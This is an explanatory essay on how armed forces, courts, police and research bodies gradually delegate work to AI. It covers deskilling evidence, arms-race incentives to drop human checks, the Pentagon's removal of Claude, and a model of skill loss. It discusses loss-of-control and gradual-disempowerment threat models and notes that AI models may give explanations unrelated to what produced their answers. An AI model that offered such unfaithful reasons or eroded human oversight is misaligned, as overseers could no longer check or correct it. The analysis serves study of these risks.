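# Gradual automation of military, scientific, police and judicial work, and the loss of human understanding and control

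## What delegating institutional work to AI means

Armed forces, research bodies, police forces and courts are giving more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), usually one task at a time and for reasons that make sense in each case. Delegation here means giving an AI system a task or decision that an institution's staff used to handle. The worry is that these steps together could leave an institution with nobody who understands its work well enough to check it, correct it or take it back. Public agencies began handing decisions to software about sixty years ago, long before modern AI, and the Dutch student grants office is an example of the whole process.

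### Four stages of delegation

At the lowest level of delegation, officials do all the work unaided. The Dutch State Student Grants Department worked this way until the mid-1960s, with officials judging every application themselves. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how they decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. The officials had great latitude and did not always use it well. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education, and a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

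The first computers stored students' details and printed the decision that the officer had made. At this drafting stage, a person still decides and the software prepares the document. Printing also led to standardized assessment, because a letter template needs fixed categories of decision and those categories need a standard method. That method determines in advance what information anyone will collect. By the early 1980s the agency had reached the approval stage, in which the computer proposed the decision and the officer accepted or rejected it. In practice, officers pressed a button to accept. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act spelled out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officers. At this exceptions stage, the form processors typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Ten years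 later the form processors were being replaced too, since students had begun to enter their own data, and the agency's key employees were its system designers.

Much of this was an improvement. Officials could no longer reduce a grant because of a car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly with full support from expert systems. But discretion had moved to the designers, who now chose how to turn a statute into code. When they coded the rules on travel expenses according to their own interpretation, an administrative court rejected it.

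The Dutch programs followed rules that people had written down. Today's language models can start at the approval stage, in work that nobody has first reduced to rules. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google-run tool that the state's employment agency was about to introduce in early 2026. A referee still holds the hearing. The tool then reviews the evidence and the relevant law and writes a ruling, which the referee must sign. NASCIO (2025), the association of American state chief information officers, stresses the referees' "complete decision-making authority" in its account of the project. In form, then, the tool is a decision-support system, which is software that filters, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides.

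Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it, and that human review could add ten to thirty minutes. For an appeal that would take ten minutes without the tool, it saves time only if the review takes less than five. The contract requires state workers to find nine in ten rulings correct, which leaves the referee to catch the errors in the rest. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," said Skip Daly, a state senator who opposes relying on the tool.

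### Understanding and control

Human understanding and human control can each exist without the other. Human understanding means that people who work in or oversee an institution can explain why it reached a result, predict when its process will fail, and redo the work another way. Human control means that people can in practice notice a wrong outcome, stop it, and change how later outcomes are produced.

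People can understand why an automated decision is unfair and still be unable to change it, as happened with Dutch traffic fines. Before 1990, a public prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Parliament then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, police cameras increasingly replaced patrol officers, and a central collection agency began sending out fines that no person had looked at. Anyone could see why it was unfair to fine a driver for disobeying a missing sign, but by the time Bovens and Zouridis wrote, the law no longer allowed a reduction on that ground and the agency had no means of granting one.

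Medicine provides the opposite case, control without full understanding. Nobody has fully explained how the drug modafinil keeps people awake, as its manufacturer acknowledges on the package insert. Doctors prescribe it anyway, watch the patient and stop if it does harm, and a regulator can withdraw it from sale. This kind of control depends heavily on the task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, classify tasks partly by how easily someone can verify the result and how far anyone can undo its effects. A patient will often report a bad reaction within days, but a court may take decades to discover a wrongful conviction, and no one can reverse an air strike.

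An institution can lose control of an algorithm without realizing it, because nobody notices that the algorithm is going wrong. DUO, the successor to the Dutch grants agency, used an algorithm to select students for home visits, which checked whether they really lived away from their parents. It scored them on age, type of education and distance from the parental home. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that the scoring led to indirect discrimination and that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked. People regained control late and from outside the agency, after journalists exposed the pattern in 2023. According to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, the government has set aside 80 million euros for the students affected.

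Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more widely, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) can cause the loss. They also insist that control is relative to particular people at a particular level, so a claim that "humans" have lost control of an institution has to specify which humans. In the Dutch case, the grants officers lost control of grants, while the legislature, whose rules now applied to every student in the same way, arguably gained some.

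### Three kinds of loss

Institutions can lose understanding in different ways, and the remedy depends on which one has occurred. The simplest is deskilling, the usual word for when individuals forget a skill or never learn it. An officer who has spent ten years accepting an AI's output will be worse at reading a shopkeeper's accounts, and a new colleague may never learn how. Practice and teaching can restore the skill while other people in the institution still do the work by hand.

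A more serious loss occurs when no one left at the institution knows how to do the work. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set out to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. It needed a classified material called Fogbank, last made in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that NNSA "had lost knowledge" of how to make it: the agency had kept few records, almost all the experienced staff had left, and most of the production plant was gone. NNSA knew that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks, but it dropped the idea of a substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, and the problems with Fogbank cost $69 million.

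The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces a reply in which NNSA denies that it ever forgot the recipe and attributes the difficulty to rebuilding a complex production line from nothing. The agency concedes that retirements made the job harder. The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge, since a recipe is less useful than it appears if nobody on the staff has ever carried it out. The loss was recoverable, and NNSA made usable Fogbank again with help from its other sites and from industry.

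Training and rehiring don't help once the work itself has become too complex for anyone to follow. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1972), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described teams of programmers who build a very large system over many years, patching in whatever technique makes it work better. Most of them have moved on by the time it enters service, and by then, he argued, no single person or small team can understand its inner workings. No one person ever held this knowledge, so the problem is not that people forgot it. The institution then makes decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly. It can't change those rules, because any substantial alteration to a system that no one understands is likely to break it, and it can't switch the system off, because too many people depend on it.

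### Why ordinary delegation was tolerable

Institutions have always delegated, and the people at the top have never understood everything done in their name. Delegating to people has well-known hazards, and Tomašev and colleagues take several of them from the study of organisations. A subordinate may have different motives from the superior and may hide information, which economists call the principal–agent problem. Juniors may be too deferential to point out a senior colleague's mistake. A manager can supervise only so many people, a limit known as the span of control.

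Delegation was bearable because someone still understood the work, and others could question that person and, if necessary, replace them. Bovens and Zouridis list the checks on officials that developed on the European continent during the twentieth century. Superiors had to countersign decisions, legal staff reviewed some of them in advance, and citizens could object to the agency and then appeal to a court, in the Netherlands without having to hire a lawyer. Similarly, a judge who cannot read a pathology report can have the pathologist cross-examined or hear from a second one. A calculator cannot be questioned, but plenty of people can redo its sums and easily expose a wrong answer.

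AI might weaken these safeguards through its breadth, speed, ease of copying and opacity. A calculator took over arithmetic and left its user to decide what to calculate. A general-purpose model can read the file, apply the law, write the ruling and then review it, so the supervisory work that displaced staff used to move into may be automated next. AI's speed also makes it harder for one person to supervise its work. By Nevada's figures, one copy of the tool could write twelve rulings an hour, while a careful referee checks between two and six.

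The effect of using many copies of one model is harder to judge. The copies will tend to make the same mistake and agree about it, so they lack the disagreements that can reveal a problem among human officers. A single update can correct every copy, more reliably than training can correct a hundred officers, but someone has to notice the mistake first.

The Dutch court could reject the travel-expenses rule because the rule could be identified. A modern AI model is opaque because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical values adjusted during training, and even its developers generally cannot derive a rule from them. Human minds are also opaque, but people err in familiar ways, and courts and managers have long experience of questioning them. An AI model will also give reasons when asked, but they may not be what produced its answer.

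### Takeoff, and the history of the worry

Much of the writing on AI risk is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff lasts days to months, and a gradual one lasts years or more. Takeoff describes what AI can do, while the ladder of delegation describes who does an institution's work, and one can change without the other. A court could still be working on paper when a takeoff begins, or it could have reached the exceptions stage years earlier with software no more capable than the Dutch grants program.

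The fear of losing understanding and control to machines predates the terms now used for it. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was impressed by programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after ten to twenty hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but warned that they could do so long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Twelve years later, Weizenbaum quoted the warning and said it already applied to target-selection systems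 in Vietnam and war games in the Pentagon. Policy makers, he wrote, kept the illusion of deciding while responsibility disappeared. The worry today is more about society's accumulated dependence on machines than about any one machine. This version owes much to a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps.

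Those warnings now apply to far more capable systems. As of December 2026, the best AI agents often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

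## Why institutions delegate and find it hard to reverse

Capable software is only one reason institutions hand work to AI. Armed forces and AI laboratories fear falling behind a rival, while courts and police forces mostly want to get through more work on the same budget. Any of these institutions may also get more accurate results, and some leaders like the idea of subordinates who never refuse an order. Rivalry is the hardest of these pressures to resist, because it can lead two careful institutions to make a choice they both regret.

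### Rivalry

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that an army without AI would be no match for one that had it, so governments will have little choice but to rely on automated defence. A simple game shows why this could lead both sides to give up their safeguards. Two rival armies each have a human check that slows their decisions but catches mistakes. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

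| | Army B keeps its check | Army B drops its check |
|---|---|---|
| **Army A keeps its check** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Army A drops its check** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Army B keeps its check, Army A gets 3 points by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it, since it can then act first. If Army B drops its check, Army A gets 0 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it. Army A therefore does one point better by dropping its check whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop their checks and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when neither army is reckless and both understand the danger and the value of the check.

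Verification could change the result. Suppose the armies agree on a penalty of 3 points for dropping the human check, and inspectors have an even chance of catching a breach. Cheating would then gain an army one point but lose it 1.5 on average, so both do better to keep the check. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals could make such an agreement to halt AI development, because militaries want the capabilities a halt would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A human check may be even harder to inspect than a halt, because an army can keep an officer in place but allow only three seconds for each decision.

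Repeated play also helps armies keep their checks. Suppose each army keeps its check for as long as the other does, and abandons it for good after a breach. The army that cheats gains one point in that round, but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating leaves it worse off as long as the chance of a further round is always above one in three, or above about 58% if the other side takes an extra round to notice. An army that expects to win outright has no later rounds to worry about, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states may see superintelligence this way, as a lead that could last indefinitely.

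The most dependable fix is to make the check much faster. If only one army then drops it, that army might get only 2.5, because it still makes the extra mistakes and gains hardly any time, and the careful army might get 2. Each army is then better off keeping the check whether or not the other does, so both will keep it out of self-interest, without a treaty. How close real armies are to this situation depends on the task, since a few seconds matter far more in shooting down a missile than in planning a campaign.

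AI laboratories are in a similar race. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. A laboratory that insisted on human review of every result would lose most of that speed. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

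### Backlogs, accuracy and obedience

Courts are under pressure to delegate because cases arrive faster than judges can hear them, not because they have a rival to keep up with. Police forces are in much the same position. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) observe in *Automating Public Services* that governments often adopt automated decision systems while their budgets are shrinking, and seldom tell the public where they use these systems. The agency keeps the savings, while a wrong decision harms a claimant who may not know that software had any part in it. An agency can therefore delegate too much even without competition. But the remedy is simpler than in an arms race, because a legislature can pay for more judges or tolerate longer queues without asking another country to do the same.

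Gains in accuracy are harder to argue against, and they are relevant to all four institutions. Expert systems raised the legal quality of decisions in agencies like the Dutch grants office. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that once AI reliably decides better than people do, relying on people becomes illogical and institutions begin to resist human decisions. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone judged unable to make them. The argument assumes that the AI acts in humanity's best interests, and an institution would need capable staff of its own to tell whether it does.

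Obedient AI systems appeal to leaders more than to the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not take bribes, build up independent power or object to orders out of conviction. That makes them attractive to governments that value stability and control most. Even totalitarian governments have needed human soldiers and police, who could refuse to fire on a crowd, and automating their work would weaken that restraint.

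A dispute in 2026 shows that a supplier can refuse as well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the software for all lawful purposes and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's statement that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The dispute is weak evidence that leaders want machines that always obey, since a government can reasonably hold that elected officials should decide what its army does within the law. But it suggests that as soldiers do less of the work, some of their power to refuse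 may pass to software companies, which a government can replace.

### How a step becomes hard to undo

Hendrycks and colleagues forecast a process of "self-reinforcing dependence". AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, then run projects, departments and whole supply chains. Once they set the pace, an institution needs still more AI to keep up. Eventually people lose the skills to take over, and nobody can switch the systems off without huge losses, as Weizenbaum had already warned. Hendrycks and colleagues do not test this forecast on actual institutions, but several parts of it are easy to recognize.

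Delegation is hard to reverse partly because an institution's workload can grow while its staff shrinks. Suppose twenty people in an office each decide five cases a day by hand, or 100 in total. The office buys an AI system and lets ten of them go. Decisions are now so quick that more people apply, and the office soon handles 300 cases a day. Returning to manual work would take sixty people, but the office has only ten, and they may be out of practice. This can happen even if the software works properly, and the growth in cases may benefit the public, which makes the change even harder to reverse.

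Staff also rebuild their procedures around the software, as the Pentagon found when it tried to remove Claude. Anthropic had announced its $200 million defence contract only in July 2025. By March 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a six-month phase-out, staff were using Claude for work that ranged from analysing intelligence to writing code. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Palantir, the contractor behind the Maven targeting and intelligence platform, had built many of Maven's workflows with Claude's coding tool and had to rebuild parts of the software. The head of another contractor estimated in the article that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. It adds that some staff deliberately delayed the change, and others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. According to Scientific American's *How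 exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the main difficulty is retraining the people who rely on a model, which takes far longer than the minutes technicians need to swap it for another.

The change took less time than that estimate. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael had an interest in reporting success, but it appears that even an organisation as large as the Pentagon replaced a deeply embedded supplier in about half a year.

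The Pentagon did not take the work back from AI, however. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael objected to the Pentagon's reliance on a single model, and the solution was to buy several. This protects the Pentagon from any one company but leaves it just as dependent on AI. One official told Vincent that staff now had to run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another could use Claude at home to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems that did not allow AI agents. If superiors come to expect the faster pace, an office that loses its agents will need twelve times as many hours for such work.

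An institution will find it harder to leave a supplier that holds its data, or the settings its staff have spent months adjusting. Pentagon developers who had built agents to sift through large amounts of data stood to lose them in the switch to another supplier. Suppliers can also end the arrangement themselves. Redden and colleagues found 61 government systems that had been cancelled or paused. Problems with procurement or ownership contributed to six of these decisions, and a company's withdrawal of its product contributed to three. Clearview AI stopped offering facial recognition in Canada during an investigation by privacy commissioners. A police force that had given up its other methods by then would have had to rebuild them at short notice.

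Lock-in can begin before the software arrives. When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A law student who expects software to draft judgments may choose another specialty, and a police force may close its course for crime analysts and spend the money on AI. The shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary, which helps make the forecast come true. Even if the software is late or disappoints, the institution still lacks the analysts it chose not to train, and may have to buy inferior software.

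### Withdrawals and bans

Institutions sometimes stop using automated systems or abandon plans for them. Redden and colleagues looked for cancelled or paused systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found 61, of which 31 had already been in use. More than half of the 61 were in policing and law. Los Angeles police used PredPol, a predictive policing program, for eleven years before dropping it in 2020, after the department's inspector general had examined the practice. The German state of Baden-Württemberg stopped using a similar program after inviting an outside review. In half of the 61 cases, officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to the decision. Poor results therefore do limit delegation, but they will do so less often if the software keeps improving.

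Another 18 of the 61 were bans or moratoriums that Redden and colleagues classed as pre-emptive, mostly on facial recognition. These show that a city council can refuse a technology, but they are weak evidence of whether police could give up one they already depended on. Stopping a system in use usually took outside pressure, and 18 of the 31 such cases involved a government review or a legal challenge. It could also take years. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money for overpaid benefits, ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and lawsuits.

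Nobody knows how many comparable systems stayed in place, since most governments keep no public register. The best available indication comes from *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026). Chappidi and Singh searched a database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned the system. That is about one in 23, even among systems that had caused public trouble, although the database probably misses quiet withdrawals. They excluded some apparent withdrawals because the system had come back. Malta halted a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed the facial analysis but kept the screening. They also surveyed AI practitioners, some of whom had dropped an in-house project because it was cheaper or easier to buy from outside, which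 can leave an institution more dependent on a supplier than before.

Schools have reversed course on AI twice. New York City and Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, but by the following August New York had dropped its opposition and Los Angeles was considering looser rules. In September 2026 both districts imposed new one-year restrictions. New York barred students up to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children, from using generative AI (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*), and Los Angeles barred its roughly 378,000 students from using it on district devices. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, attributes much of the change to organized parents and teachers, whose protests had already made New York withdraw a more permissive draft, and expects them to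 fight any attempt to lift the restrictions. But New York's teachers may still use AI to plan lessons and for operational tasks (ABC News, 2026, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*), so the schools have not taken back the work that their staff delegate.

These reversals had some advantages that other institutions may lack. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment as a decision by people with jurisdiction over the system, and in most of these cases such people existed and did not themselves depend on the software. A city councillor, for example, can vote against predictive policing without changing their own daily work. The people affected could also see the harm, or at least read about it, and had lawyers, journalists or parents' groups to take up their cause. The old way of working was still available, since teachers had taught without chatbots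 four years earlier and police officers had never stopped patrolling. A school district could also ban chatbots for a year without becoming more vulnerable to attack by a rival, as a military might.

Military targeting has few of these advantages. Much of the software is secret, the people it harms are often foreigners with no access to the courts, and a commander who gives up the software has to consider what the enemy will do. The Pentagon had ample authority to remove Claude and used it, but only to change suppliers. Courts are better placed to reverse a step because they work largely in public and have no enemy to keep up with. They can still do so as long as they have enough people who know how to do the work.

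## How staff lose the knowledge needed to do and check the work

People can stay in charge of a task and still lose the ability to do it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how this happens in automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate every task they can specify and leave the rare, hard cases to a human operator. The operator usually takes over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. But after months of watching the computer, the operator's skills have declined from lack of practice.

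Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote that a practised operator can move an industrial process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots and corrects, then has to work out whether the wobble comes from a fault in the plant or from their own handling. Judgment fades too, because people remember best the knowledge they use often. They gain that knowledge by acting and seeing the result, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. The most successful automatic systems may therefore need the most spending on training, since their operators rarely get to intervene.

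Automation can prevent newcomers from learning skills as well as weaken the skills of experts. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a plant by hand. A newcomer's failure to learn is harder to detect than an expert's decline. A hospital can compare a doctor's results with last year's, but a trainee who has always worked with AI has no record from before using it. The institution may also look safe for years while older staff make up for the skills newcomers lack, then lose most of its skill when those older staff retire.

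### Experts who work with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. This let the researchers compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before AI arrived with their unaided work in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

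The drop of six percentage points has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, and it persisted when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose by about 74%. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The largest falls came at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, which can happen by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

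Even on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided in the autumn. Perhaps AI made up for half of a real loss of skill, or perhaps detection fell both with and without AI because the clinics were busier. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill, given that the doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular help left the doctors less motivated and less focused when working without it. That would be a change of habit, which might fade if the clinics removed the AI.

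In a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The margin of error allows for a modest loss but not one as large as in Poland, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

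The seven less experienced doctors in Norway improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, the last figure was no better or worse than the first. This is only partly reassuring, because about 17 months separated the first phase from the last. That is long enough for a trainee to improve, so AI could have slowed their learning without causing a visible fall. Some of them also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

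A third colonoscopy study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), also found no loss of skill. It followed one centre for three years after the centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 4,712 patients and found that adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved there. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. The team later acknowledged in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the doctors had worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes it hard to tell what they had learned from AI.

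The evidence for lasting damage to experts' skills currently comes from one Polish study, whose result has many possible explanations. Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The review relied on the Polish study alone for lost skill and missed the other two, so the case is weaker than even its cautious conclusion suggests.

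*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which draws on evidence from aviation and medicine, proposes a better experiment. An employer would introduce an AI checking tool to its teams in random order and regularly test how well they work without it. Randomly chosen teams would also get extra practice. If unaided work got worse the longer a team had the tool, and extra practice prevented the decline, lost practice would be the likely cause. Simply comparing results before and after the tool's introduction cannot distinguish lost skill from reduced effort or a change in the cases.

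### Newcomers who learn with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is better, because it comes from randomized trials. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

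The widest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding and explaining errors in code, which people need to check an AI's work. According to Shen and Tamkin, the gap arose because programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them on their own. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to keep juniors as reviewers of AI output, because the assistant removed the experience that teaches people to review.

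Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write all the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

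The session lasted about an hour, so the trial measured what people failed to learn that day, not what they would know after a year in the job. The assistant was GPT-4o, a chatbot released in 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which write code with less prompting.

Trials in other subjects have found similar effects. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes a trial by Bastani and colleagues of roughly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better in practice than students without access, but 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. A version of the tool designed as a tutor largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Liu and colleagues ran a shorter trial in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI that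 would give them the answer. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that the people who had used AI then did worse on their own and gave up more readily.

Other studies give weaker evidence of harm, or none. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But people chose whether to ask for help, so those who did may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 study that found no later loss of skill, and cautions that the trials in which people did worse do not show that the harm lasts. AI can evidently reduce learning in the short term, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) observes that outcomes in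 controlled experiments vary substantially with the design of the interaction.

### From individuals to institutions

These studies all measured individuals, mostly over hours or months, and the longest lasted less than four years. None followed an institution for decades, which is how long the staff of the American nuclear weapons complex took to lose their experience of making Fogbank. An institution's own records may not reveal such a loss either. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, data on AI use mostly show how people apply skills they already have, and reveal little about whether newcomers are developing new ones. For example, a court could count the rulings its clerks produce each week and still not know whether any clerk could write one without AI.

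Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, gives yearly rates at which institutions lose the capacity to challenge AI, and calculates that the loss could become irreversible within about two decades. The rates lack a sound basis. As evidence that complex skills fade within months, Sahoo cites an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. One of the sources for the skill that organisations lose when people in key roles leave is a paper on superintelligence and corporate capitalism. The main equation also has no term for recovery, so capacity can only fall or stay level whatever rates one chooses, which means the equation assumes the decline it is supposed to demonstrate.

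A simpler model, which allows for recovery, can show how losses might build up. Its numbers are invented, so it is an illustration and not a forecast. Let H be the skill of an office's staff, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and let d be the share of the work that the office delegates to AI. Each year, practice on the remaining work restores some of the missing skill, and H rises by r(1 − d)(1 − H). Disuse also removes some of the skill that is left, and H falls by a·d·H. The rates r and a set how quickly people learn and forget. H stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

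H = r(1 − d) / (r(1 − d) + a·d)

Suppose that r is 0.3 and a is 0.1, so that people learn three times as readily as they forget.

| Share of work delegated (d) | Skill in the long run (H) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.06 |

An office loses most of its skill in the later stages of delegation. It loses a quarter of its skill when it delegates the first half of its work, and half when it delegates the next 40%, because each step removes a larger share of the practice that remains. Going from 50% to 60% delegated removes a fifth of the remaining practice, while going from 90% to 98% removes four-fifths. An office that has delegated half its work without much harm therefore has little idea what will happen at 90%.

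Skill eventually falls to the same level whether an office delegates work gradually or all at once, provided it ends up delegating the same share. Suppose one office delegates 90% of its work at once, and another reaches 90% in equal steps over twenty years. In the model, skill after those twenty years is about 0.31 in the first office and 0.56 in the second. After another twenty, it is about 0.25 in the first and 0.27 in the second. Tests given in the year the slower office reaches 90% could mislead it, because its staff still have more than twice the skill they will eventually keep. The slower approach does give managers more time to notice the decline and respond, which the model leaves out.

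The figures depend heavily on the invented rates. If unused skill faded at a fifth of the assumed rate, an office that delegated 90% of its work would keep about 0.63 of its skill instead of 0.25. The model also assumes that every case is equally instructive. If the cases left to people are hard and frequent, people may maintain their skills with much less work. Bainbridge similarly observed that operators of plants with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in a normal day.

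### Keeping the skill

The most direct remedy is for staff to do some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control of the plant for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. An army could plan some of its exercises without AI, and judges could draft a few judgments a month unaided. In the invented model, an office that takes back a tenth of its total work rises from 0.25 to 0.43 in the long run if it had delegated 90%, but only from 0.75 to 0.82 if it had delegated half. Drills therefore help most where delegation has gone furthest, but those offices may also have the fewest people left to run them.

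Bainbridge offered drills as suggestions for discussion and did not test them. Drills cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so trainers can only prepare people for these by teaching general strategies and letting them practise on problems that are new to them, even if the trainer knows the answer. Skills that need fast and exact reactions also require a realistic simulator, which is expensive.

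With rotation, staff use AI on some days and not on others, so they practise during ordinary work. The colonoscopy studies tested this by accident, because the doctors in Poland and at Okumura's centre alternated in this way. Detection without AI fell in Poland but not at Okumura's centre. Rotation may therefore be enough to preserve a skill, but the Polish result is a reason to keep measuring that skill.

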